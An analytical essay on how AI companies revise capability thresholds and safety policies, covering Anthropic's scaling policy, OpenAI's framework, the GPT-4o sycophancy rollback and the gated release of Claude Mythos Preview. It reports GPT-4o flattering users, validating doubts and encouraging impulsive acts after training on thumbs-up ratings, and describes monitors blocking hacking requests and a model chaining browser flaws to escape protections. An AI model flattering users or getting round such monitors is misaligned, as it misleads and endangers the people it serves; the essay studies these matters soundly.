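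Many models now pass the easy tests without having shown that they can do the dangerous task. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as its example. Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but these results do not show that the risk is high either.

The first version of the policy tried to allow for uncertainty with a safety margin. A model was supposed to stay below a threshold even if Anthropic scaled it up by a factor of six. After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it had no technique that could predict such a margin with confidence.

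In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the number and stopped specifying tests in advance. Instead, it required its staff to argue that each model was far enough below the thresholds. It explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Thirteen months after publishing the policy, Anthropic had given up most of its fixed tests but kept a fixed rule for acting on the results.

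### Safeguards without proof of danger

That rule had its first big test in May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. As Karnofsky explains, Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It had not proved that any of its models could help a novice make a weapon.

This is a point in favour of fixed rules. The policy placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to do without the safeguards, so an unclear result led to more protection. If the policy had required safeguards only after someone proved the danger, the same result would not have triggered them. When many models can't be proved either safe without safeguards or dangerous, the burden of proof can matter more than exactly where the threshold is set.

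Anthropic then sought better evidence by supporting an extensive trial in a real laboratory, which should resemble the dangerous task much more closely than written questions do. The results were ambiguous too. In February 2026, more than nine months after Anthropic had switched on the safeguards, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Anthropic says part of the problem is speed, because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. If an old model clearly helped people in the laboratory, newer ones probably would too, but a finding that it did not help is only weak evidence that newer ones won't. A slow trial can therefore give reason for concern about a new model, but it can rarely show that the model is safe to release.

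The uncertainty was tolerable inside Anthropic because the company was able to put the safeguards in place, but it was a bigger problem outside. METR had hoped in 2023 that good tests would eventually show sceptics and pessimists who was right, and Anthropic had planned to use the evidence from a crossed threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act. Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out the danger was unlikely to persuade them. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for the evidence to convince the world.

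A company that writes its own rules can also loosen them, as Anthropic did the same month. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The earlier text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers the standard had to protect against. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Anthropic argued in its public changelog that weapons makers were more likely to use a jailbreak than stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic weakened the requirement in the month it had to meet it, and did not need outside approval.

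### When every new model passes

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates safe models from unsafe ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company offered only to selected partners, described what happens to a risk assessment once its tests are saturated.

Anthropic used a set of AI research tasks to rule out that a model could dramatically speed up AI research. One task was to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of human work, and Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup. The models just before it had also passed nearly all the tasks. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer provided evidence that a model was below the threshold, although some scores were still useful for comparing models.

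Anthropic then had to rely more on trends and staff reports. To measure the trend, it combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index and compared how fast its models improved in an earlier and a later period. Progress sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the company divided the periods. The estimate was rough, partly because few benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview.

The threshold was roughly a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI, so most of this range would have exceeded it if AI had caused the acceleration. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains to human research. It called this its most direct evidence, and also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly.

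Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with staff, as they had in its previous survey, but it did not do so this time. It placed the model below the threshold mainly because staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

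People who work with a model every day may well notice weaknesses that no test measures, so the judgement could easily be right. But outsiders can't repeat an impression the way they can repeat a test. METR's complaint about the small sample in Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 applies here too. The threshold and the consequences of crossing it remained, but the company had lost the easy, repeatable way to show that a model was below it.

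The problem continued after Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

When the required safeguard takes little work, a developer can avoid deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold by acting as though it had. Anthropic did this in February 2026. At the time, its policy required a written case about the risk of misaligned models once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not, but said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one. Developers would find this approach much harder to accept if the policy required a pause instead of a report.

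### Thresholds that cover too much

The Mythos Preview system card also shows a problem with the wording of an Anthropic threshold. The threshold covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to make new chemical or biological weapons. The weapons had to be potentially far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

Anthropic admitted that Mythos Preview and many other models were already over this threshold if it was read very literally, because they make such teams more productive in general. The company had meant a much larger change, like the effect of giving a team continuous access to a world-leading expert, and by that meaning it concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold. Seven weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the text. A model now crosses the threshold if it lets a well-resourced team complete the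 whole process without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries that the new wording ignores other ways a model could help. He now expects any leading AI company whose model technically crosses a threshold in a harmless way to change the threshold or otherwise get around it. He also expects the companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. Even so, he wants them to stick to thresholds that seem not to fit, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to disregard a threshold.

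The first version of Anthropic's policy provides some support for his prediction. It had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level originally described, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards after all, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation.

The threshold for automated AI research has been just as hard to word, and Anthropic admits that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026 Anthropic described it as the ability to compress two years of progress into one. In April it clarified that this meant progress in what AI can do, because readers could have taken it to mean researchers' productivity. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it would have been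 much slower without AI.

Some of these revisions look justified. Someone who writes a threshold years in advance has to describe an ability that no model yet has, and the description may later fit harmless models or miss dangerous ones. If the company follows the wording, it wastes effort on false alarms. If it follows the intent instead, it has to use discretion, which the written rule was supposed to limit. A court can settle what a legal rule means, but Anthropic wrote, interpreted and then changed this rule itself.

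Mowshowitz's suggestion is least burdensome when a threshold calls for modest safeguards. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic's current policy requires protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses. Following the old wording literally until the company replaced it might have blocked more harmless questions from biologists. Following the old policy's higher thresholds in the same way would have been far more burdensome.

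### Why the promise changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with this promise. Version 3 dropped it and separated the company's own promises from its recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade others, American politics had turned away from safety rules and towards competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to provide the safeguards at the higher levels. On the last point, it cited the research organisation RAND, whose highest security standard is meant to stop top-priority attacks by the world's most capable hackers. RAND says this standard is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from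 the national security community.

Anthropic had never fully defined what safeguards its higher levels required, so it could have chosen safeguards that were easy to achieve. It says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and it instead admitted that it could not promise to do everything it thought necessary.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and mainly gave up promises about the future. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, gives the example of protecting model weights from theft by states. The old policy included this protection in its next level, but the new one makes it a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also dropped the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, two weeks after saying how hard it was to rule out that a model had reached it. It did add a separate category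 for models that might sabotage sensitive work, so it still considered that danger.

### The argument over pressure

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the old policy had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to prepare the required safeguards in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company while rivals carried on, with little benefit to the public.

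This created the pressure he describes to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He felt similar pressure to say that safeguards were on track. He argues that people writing a risk report can be more honest, because an unwelcome answer does not automatically stop the company's work.

But commercial pressure remains after the consequence is removed, and the added discretion may make its influence harder for outsiders to see. Under the old rule, an executive who wanted to release a model had to argue that it was below a threshold or that its safeguards were good enough. Under the new one, the executive can accept that the risk is real and argue that the benefits justify it. Critics can use a test result to rebut a claim about a capability, but they will find it much harder to show that a company has weighed risks and benefits wrongly, especially when it has withheld some of the evidence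 from the public.

Critics also object that Anthropic dropped the promise just as it was becoming hard to keep. One commenter on Karnofsky's post says that Anthropic employees had insisted more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. By the commenter's account, they dismissed a warning that security against states was unachievable and that the company would change this requirement before it had to meet it. The commenter considers the rewrite a meaningful breach of a promise, even though the text had always allowed revisions.

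Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression it had bound itself to pause, and takes significant responsibility for the change. But he says that a pause by one company was never a central aim of such policies, and he does not believe any leading developer would slow down significantly because of one. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025. He argues that waiting until a threshold forced a pause would have sent a worse signal, because other companies would have seen that they could scrap such a promise as soon as it hurt them.

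Both sides could be right about the incentives. People have a reason to misread the evidence when the consequence is severe, and to excuse what they find when no consequence is fixed. Anthropic's later conduct does not show which problem is worse. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which fits Karnofsky's view that authors can now be franker. But the higher rating did not oblige the company to stop anything, so Anthropic gave up little by publishing it. In April it had decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the general public, although its policy did not require this. A company can therefore use its discretion to be careful, but nobody could have held Anthropic to such a decision.

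As an alternative to Karnofsky's remedy, Anthropic could have kept the consequence and let an independent body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The body's staff would have had less reason to avoid a finding that triggered the consequence, but this would not have solved the problem of ambiguous tests or of rivals that continued development. Karnofsky says that suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because many people in AI safety have social or financial ties to Anthropic's employees.

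Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who speak for themselves rather than for GovAI, take a position between the two sides. Their first reaction was rather negative because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have warned the world convincingly, whereas a report that admits high risk but justifies release would attract much less attention.

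Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause after they considered the alternatives. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind. It could also have kept the promise and used an exception already in the policy, but that would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer that Anthropic drop the promise and explain why, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise that the company will not follow.

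The exception matters to Williams and Freund's view because it means the promise was never absolute. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought it lost less by dropping the promise than some critics believed.

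Williams and Freund still want firmer commitments. Anthropic could promise to assign a minimum number of staff to its safety goals, for example, or require its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. These promises would burden the company far less than an open-ended pause, and an outsider could check whether it had kept them. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

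### How other companies leave themselves room

OpenAI's thresholds have two levels. A model has "high" capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "critical" capability if it could introduce unprecedented new ones, according to All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*. At the high level, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. At the critical level, they must also do so during development. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficient, but "sufficiently minimize" still leaves a lot to judgement.

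OpenAI has also found it easier to doubt that a model is safe than to prove it dangerous. In August 2026 it tested Astra, then an upcoming model, and consulted experts. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability. As with ASL-3, the company did not claim to have shown that the model had this ability.

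Competition can change what OpenAI requires. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Before the 2025 update, OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium risk".

In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) added Tracked Capability Levels, a set of thresholds below its main ones, the Critical Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, explains that a model that reaches one of these lower levels gets an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk, before it becomes critical. The company also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insider threats, some of which Anthropic excluded from ASL-3 in 2025.

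The lower levels may help with both problems Anthropic met. A company can act on weaker evidence when the first response is modest, and it has less reason to deny that a model has reached a level if the consequence is not a pause. Anthropic mentions in its current policy that adding earlier thresholds of this kind might make sense for automated research.

Google DeepMind also leaves room for judgement. It makes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" based on a broad assessment of each model (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, an internal body must approve a safety case before wide deployment. The company can therefore release a model above a threshold if that body accepts the safety case. ConductAtlas also notes Google DeepMind's view that its security measures will bring their full benefit only if the rest of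 the industry adopts them.

OpenAI starts with demanding safeguards and may relax them if a competitor goes ahead, which resembles Anthropic's old exception. Anthropic now starts with the safeguards it thinks it can achieve alone and promises more if it has a clear lead or if its competitors do more.

If every competitor with a model that can automate AI research can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic promises to delay its own models until its safeguards are at least as good. The promise no longer applies if even one of those competitors can't make that argument. Anthropic also says it will make a significant effort to match any competitor's much better safeguard if the cost is similar, but it does not promise to delay a release in the meantime.

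All these arrangements require a company to judge its rivals' models and safeguards, often from the outside. OpenAI would have to decide whether a competitor's model was similar to its own, when a favourable answer would let it release a product. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply.

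## Two release decisions the fixed criteria did not settle: GPT-4o and Claude Mythos Preview

Companies' capability thresholds do not cover every danger of a release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. A year later Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because it was so good at hacking. No fixed criterion required either company to hold back, so each had to decide how much weight to give its own staff's observations.

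### How the GPT-4o update passed its review

At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's fuller account of what went wrong with the update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company uses several scores to decide which answers to reward in reinforcement learning. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this score rewarded agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked good separately had together weakened the main score that kept sycophancy in check.

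Before release, OpenAI put its updates through several kinds of review:

- Offline evaluations used fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality.
- In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked to the model at length to see whether anything seemed wrong.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch. They mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.
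- Models that might be at the frontier also went through red teaming and tests for severe harms such as cyberattacks.
- Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

The offline results generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

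OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a danger. Staff had discussed it in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Its researchers were also studying whether people came to rely on the model emotionally. But none of this work had led to a test that OpenAI required before releasing an update.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's unease outweighed good test results. It released the update on 24 and 25 April, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous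 version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later said that launching the update was "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests override the vibe checks. The training may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If so, a sycophancy test would have had to include that message to catch the whole problem.

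### What the warning was worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why the good scores could not cancel the testers' warning. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of updates have a serious fault that the usual tests do not measure, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones.

Out of 1,000 updates, 50 would be faulty, and testers would warn about 30 of them. They would also warn about roughly 143 of the 950 sound ones. The chance that an update with a warning is faulty is therefore:

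P(fault | warning) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.03 / 0.1725 ≈ 17%

Odds make it easier to add more evidence. Before the warning, the odds of a fault are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The warning is four times as likely with a faulty update as with a sound one (0.60 / 0.15), so it raises the odds to 4 to 19, which is again a probability of about 17%.

A good test score changes the odds in the same way, by an amount that depends on how often faulty updates get good scores compared with sound ones. If the test does not measure sycophancy, a sycophantic update is as likely to do well as a sound one, so a good score leaves the odds unchanged. A thousand more questions on mathematics would still leave the chance of this fault at 17%, although they could show that the update had not damaged the model's mathematics.

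The A/B test may have been misleading as well as uninformative. People can enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic update might be more likely than a sound one to do well in the test. The table gives some possible figures, each applied separately after the testers' warning.

| Further evidence | How often a faulty update gets this result | How often a sound update gets it | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
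| Good scores on tests that don't measure the fault | 90% | 90% | 17% |
| Good ratings from users who enjoy flattery | 90% | 75% | 20% |
| A pass on a test of sycophancy | 10% | 95% | 2% |

Only the last result would have justified setting the warning aside. To get it, OpenAI would first have had to work out what the testers were sensing, perhaps by asking them for the conversations that bothered them and looking for a pattern.

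Even with good testers, about five out of six updates that drew a warning would be sound on these figures, so a company that cancelled all of them would waste a lot of work. Delaying them is easier to justify, because waiting is better if releasing a faulty update would do more than about six times as much harm as the delay. That would probably have been true of a week of further checks on a routine change to a chatbot's personality.

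More than one tester had doubts about GPT-4o. Two independent warnings from testers with the same error rates would raise the chance of a fault in the update to about 46%. But colleagues who share tastes or have discussed the model with each other may provide little more evidence than one of them would alone.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would formally treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and made-up facts as possible reasons to block a launch. It would do this based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B results looked good. Volunteers would try some models before release. OpenAI had considered the April update too subtle to announce, but it now promised to announce even small changes and explain their known limitations.

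The promise about sycophancy tests is the easiest to check. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included results from such a test, on which GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o. It is harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI now gives more weight to its testers. If the company delays an update because two people dislike its tone, the public will not normally hear of it, and OpenAI did not promise to publish its testers' objections.

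### No threshold for hacking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, five days after the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The policy's four capability thresholds covered known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not hacking by the model's users. In the system card, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risks covered by the policy remained low. It thought the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even if it offered the model to everyone. In a footnote, it added that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy allowed this decision because it let Anthropic take precautions beyond those required.

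Anthropic does cover hacking in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet legal requirements. In June 2026 it described two tiers of hacking risk in the framework. A model in the lower tier gives meaningful help with known methods of attack but needs people to complete a large operation. A model in the upper tier can conduct whole operations by itself and develop new methods. Anthropic put Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview with slightly stronger hacking skills overall, in the lower tier, so Mythos Preview would probably have belonged there too.

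A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* disputed that the footnote showed the policy had failed to control the release. The commenter thought Anthropic might mean only that the danger was specific and fell outside the general risks the policy was written for. On either reading, a company that followed only the four thresholds could have sold the model to anyone.

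### Benchmarks and real software

Anthropic's fixed hacking tests could no longer show how dangerous Mythos Preview was. The model solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of security puzzles, on each of ten attempts. It scored 83% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real programs, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. That was a clear improvement, but Opus 4.6 was already on sale, and nobody had set a score at which a model would be too dangerous to release.

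The more persuasive evidence came from several weeks of work on real software by a small team at Anthropic, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The team looked for previously unknown flaws, because a model might have memorised old ones in training. The team put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in roughly one paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where flaws might be, and ran the program to check its guesses. This is close to the flaw hypothesis method that Weissman published in 1973, with the model carrying out most of the steps.

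To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the team assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain a serious flaw. Another copy then reviewed the reports and discarded trivial ones. Human specialists checked the most serious findings before Anthropic reported them to the software's developers.

The model found thousands of flaws that it rated serious. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. Mythos Preview could also write exploits, programs that use a flaw to do what an attacker wants. It once combined four flaws in a web browser to escape the protections around it. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one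 the next morning.

The staff were testing for a known risk, that AI might help hackers, and they could tell when an attack had worked. The work was open-ended in its choice of software and had no answer key, so the results were not capped by the maximum score on someone else's scale.

Anthropic turned part of this work into a repeatable test. It gave models a set of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to write exploits. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. But nearly all of the successes relied on the same two flaws, so a reader who saw only the first score might have thought the model could exploit a much wider variety of flaws than it had. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models.

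Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports so that it could later prove it had held them at the time. Contractors reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, but Anthropic had hired them.

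Outside testers to whom Anthropic gave an early version of the model found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model failed on a separate simulation of industrial equipment. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a step up from earlier models at a time when models' cyber capabilities were already improving rapidly.

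Anthropic decided to give the model to organisations that could use it for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that look after important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. It monitored their requests for signs of misuse but did not block any automatically, because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers.

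### Checking the claims afterwards

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) explained that Anthropic's staff had worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks. When they tested it, no public benchmark of this skill was hard enough, but two harder ones soon appeared. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control of the targeted software for 21 of 41 flaws, while no other model under the same conditions did so for any. On ExploitGym, it succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks using the intended flaw, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

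The fixed tests confirmed the hands-on finding, but only after Anthropic had made its decision. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on both benchmarks, although ExploitBench's authors verified the results.

Some critics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models equally capable because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview or used tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

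Epoch AI was less sure about the discovery of new flaws, the source of Anthropic's most striking examples. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that were not real. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main practical advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

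This supports the concern about exploits more than the claim of a breakthrough in finding flaws. It does not show how much damage a general release in April would have done. Epoch AI expects that wide access to such abilities would force developers to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. Because Anthropic restricted access, nobody can test that prediction for this model.

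### The release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly the company had gone from judging that no existing safeguards were enough to releasing such a model. The new model has two forms with the same weights. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners.

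Fable 5 has two layers of protection against hacking. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. If it finds something suspicious, a separate AI model helps decide whether to block the exchange. When an exchange is blocked on most of Anthropic's products, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the safeguards triggered on 407 of 410 attempts, though only after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were extremely difficult but not impossible to break, and FAR.AI's later tests did not break them.

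Anthropic made the filters broad so that it could release the model sooner, and planned to make them more precise later. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said more than 95% of sessions were unaffected. The rest presumably included some harmless requests, such as those from security staff checking their own systems. In October Anthropic widened a programme that gives approved security professionals access with fewer blocks.

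This sequence resembles an if-then commitment. Anthropic found a dangerous ability, kept the model back, built safeguards and then released a protected version. But it had not written such a commitment beforehand. In April it said that it needed better safeguards before it could offer such models widely, but it did not publish a standard that the safeguards had to meet. An outsider could not have predicted from its policy whether the wait would last nine weeks or two years.

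Anthropic also did more in biology than its policy required. It judged that Mythos 5 did not quite reach the threshold for new biological weapons, but was much less certain of this than it had been about earlier models. It therefore gave Fable 5 new filters for advanced biological research.

Despite the company's caution, not everyone was satisfied that it was following its own rules. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* accuses it of missing the deadline its policy set for an analysis of the model's risks. The accusation is hard to assess partly because the release date is unclear. Anthropic published its analysis with the announcement on 7 April, but many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

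### Why the two companies decided differently

OpenAI treated good test results as a reason to release its GPT-4o update, even though the tests did not cover what was bothering its staff. Anthropic did not conclude that it could release Claude Mythos Preview just because the model had crossed no threshold. The same criteria can therefore lead to different decisions, depending on whether a company considers passing them sufficient for release or only necessary.

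Anthropic's staff also had a much easier case to make. They could show an executive a working attack on a web browser, and another specialist could run it. OpenAI's testers had only a feeling about the model's tone. Any company would find it harder to act on a feeling like that, so it matters whether someone has the time and authority to investigate it before launch.

The decisions also differed in how much each company stood to lose by waiting. OpenAI could have kept the old version of GPT-4o for another week without losing much. Anthropic gave up general sales of its most capable model for two months, though it still charged some partners for later use and got a great deal of attention. Announcing that a model is too powerful to release also advertises the company that built it. The danger could still be real, but this is a reason to give Epoch AI's review more weight than Anthropic's description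 of its own restraint.

People at both companies knew about the general danger, so neither case is a clear example of a risk that nobody had listed. OpenAI had a written principle against sycophancy but no release test for it, and Anthropic had tests for hacking but no threshold for it in its main policy. In both cases, hands-on work showed, or at least hinted, that the danger had become serious in a particular model.

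Most of the evidence comes from the companies. OpenAI published its account after a failure that its users could see. If testers had felt uneasy about an earlier update that turned out to be fine, OpenAI would have had little reason to write about it. The two cases show that fixed tests can miss a fault while experienced people notice something, and that a company can act on such people's findings without a rule, but they don't show how often those people are right.

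### Alarms that may have been false

One possible counterexample is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI's staff feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam, so the company published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. By then the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and two young researchers had already built and published a similar model. Many people at the time thought the alarm had been excessive.

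GPT-2 is an imperfect counterexample. The staff had predicted how other people would use the model, which is much harder than noticing how it behaves. The delay also gave researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text, and may have discouraged some misuse. Finding no misuse is another blank result, and its value depends on how hard OpenAI and its partners looked. Still, the full model did no obvious harm after its release, so OpenAI's staff probably overestimated its danger.

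The Mythos Preview system card contains a smaller example. During the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic made several claims that the model had independently produced a major piece of research. If true, these would have been a serious warning about automated AI research. Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an idea a person had given it.

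The same staff were largely right about the model's exploits but too impressed by its research. An exploit either works or it doesn't, but it takes time to establish who deserves credit for an idea. To learn how far to trust its testers, a company would have to record every warning before release and later note whether it was justified, even if the model caused no trouble. It would also need to record faulty releases that drew no warning. With enough cases, it could replace the invented 60% and 15% in the GPT-4o example with figures from its own records.
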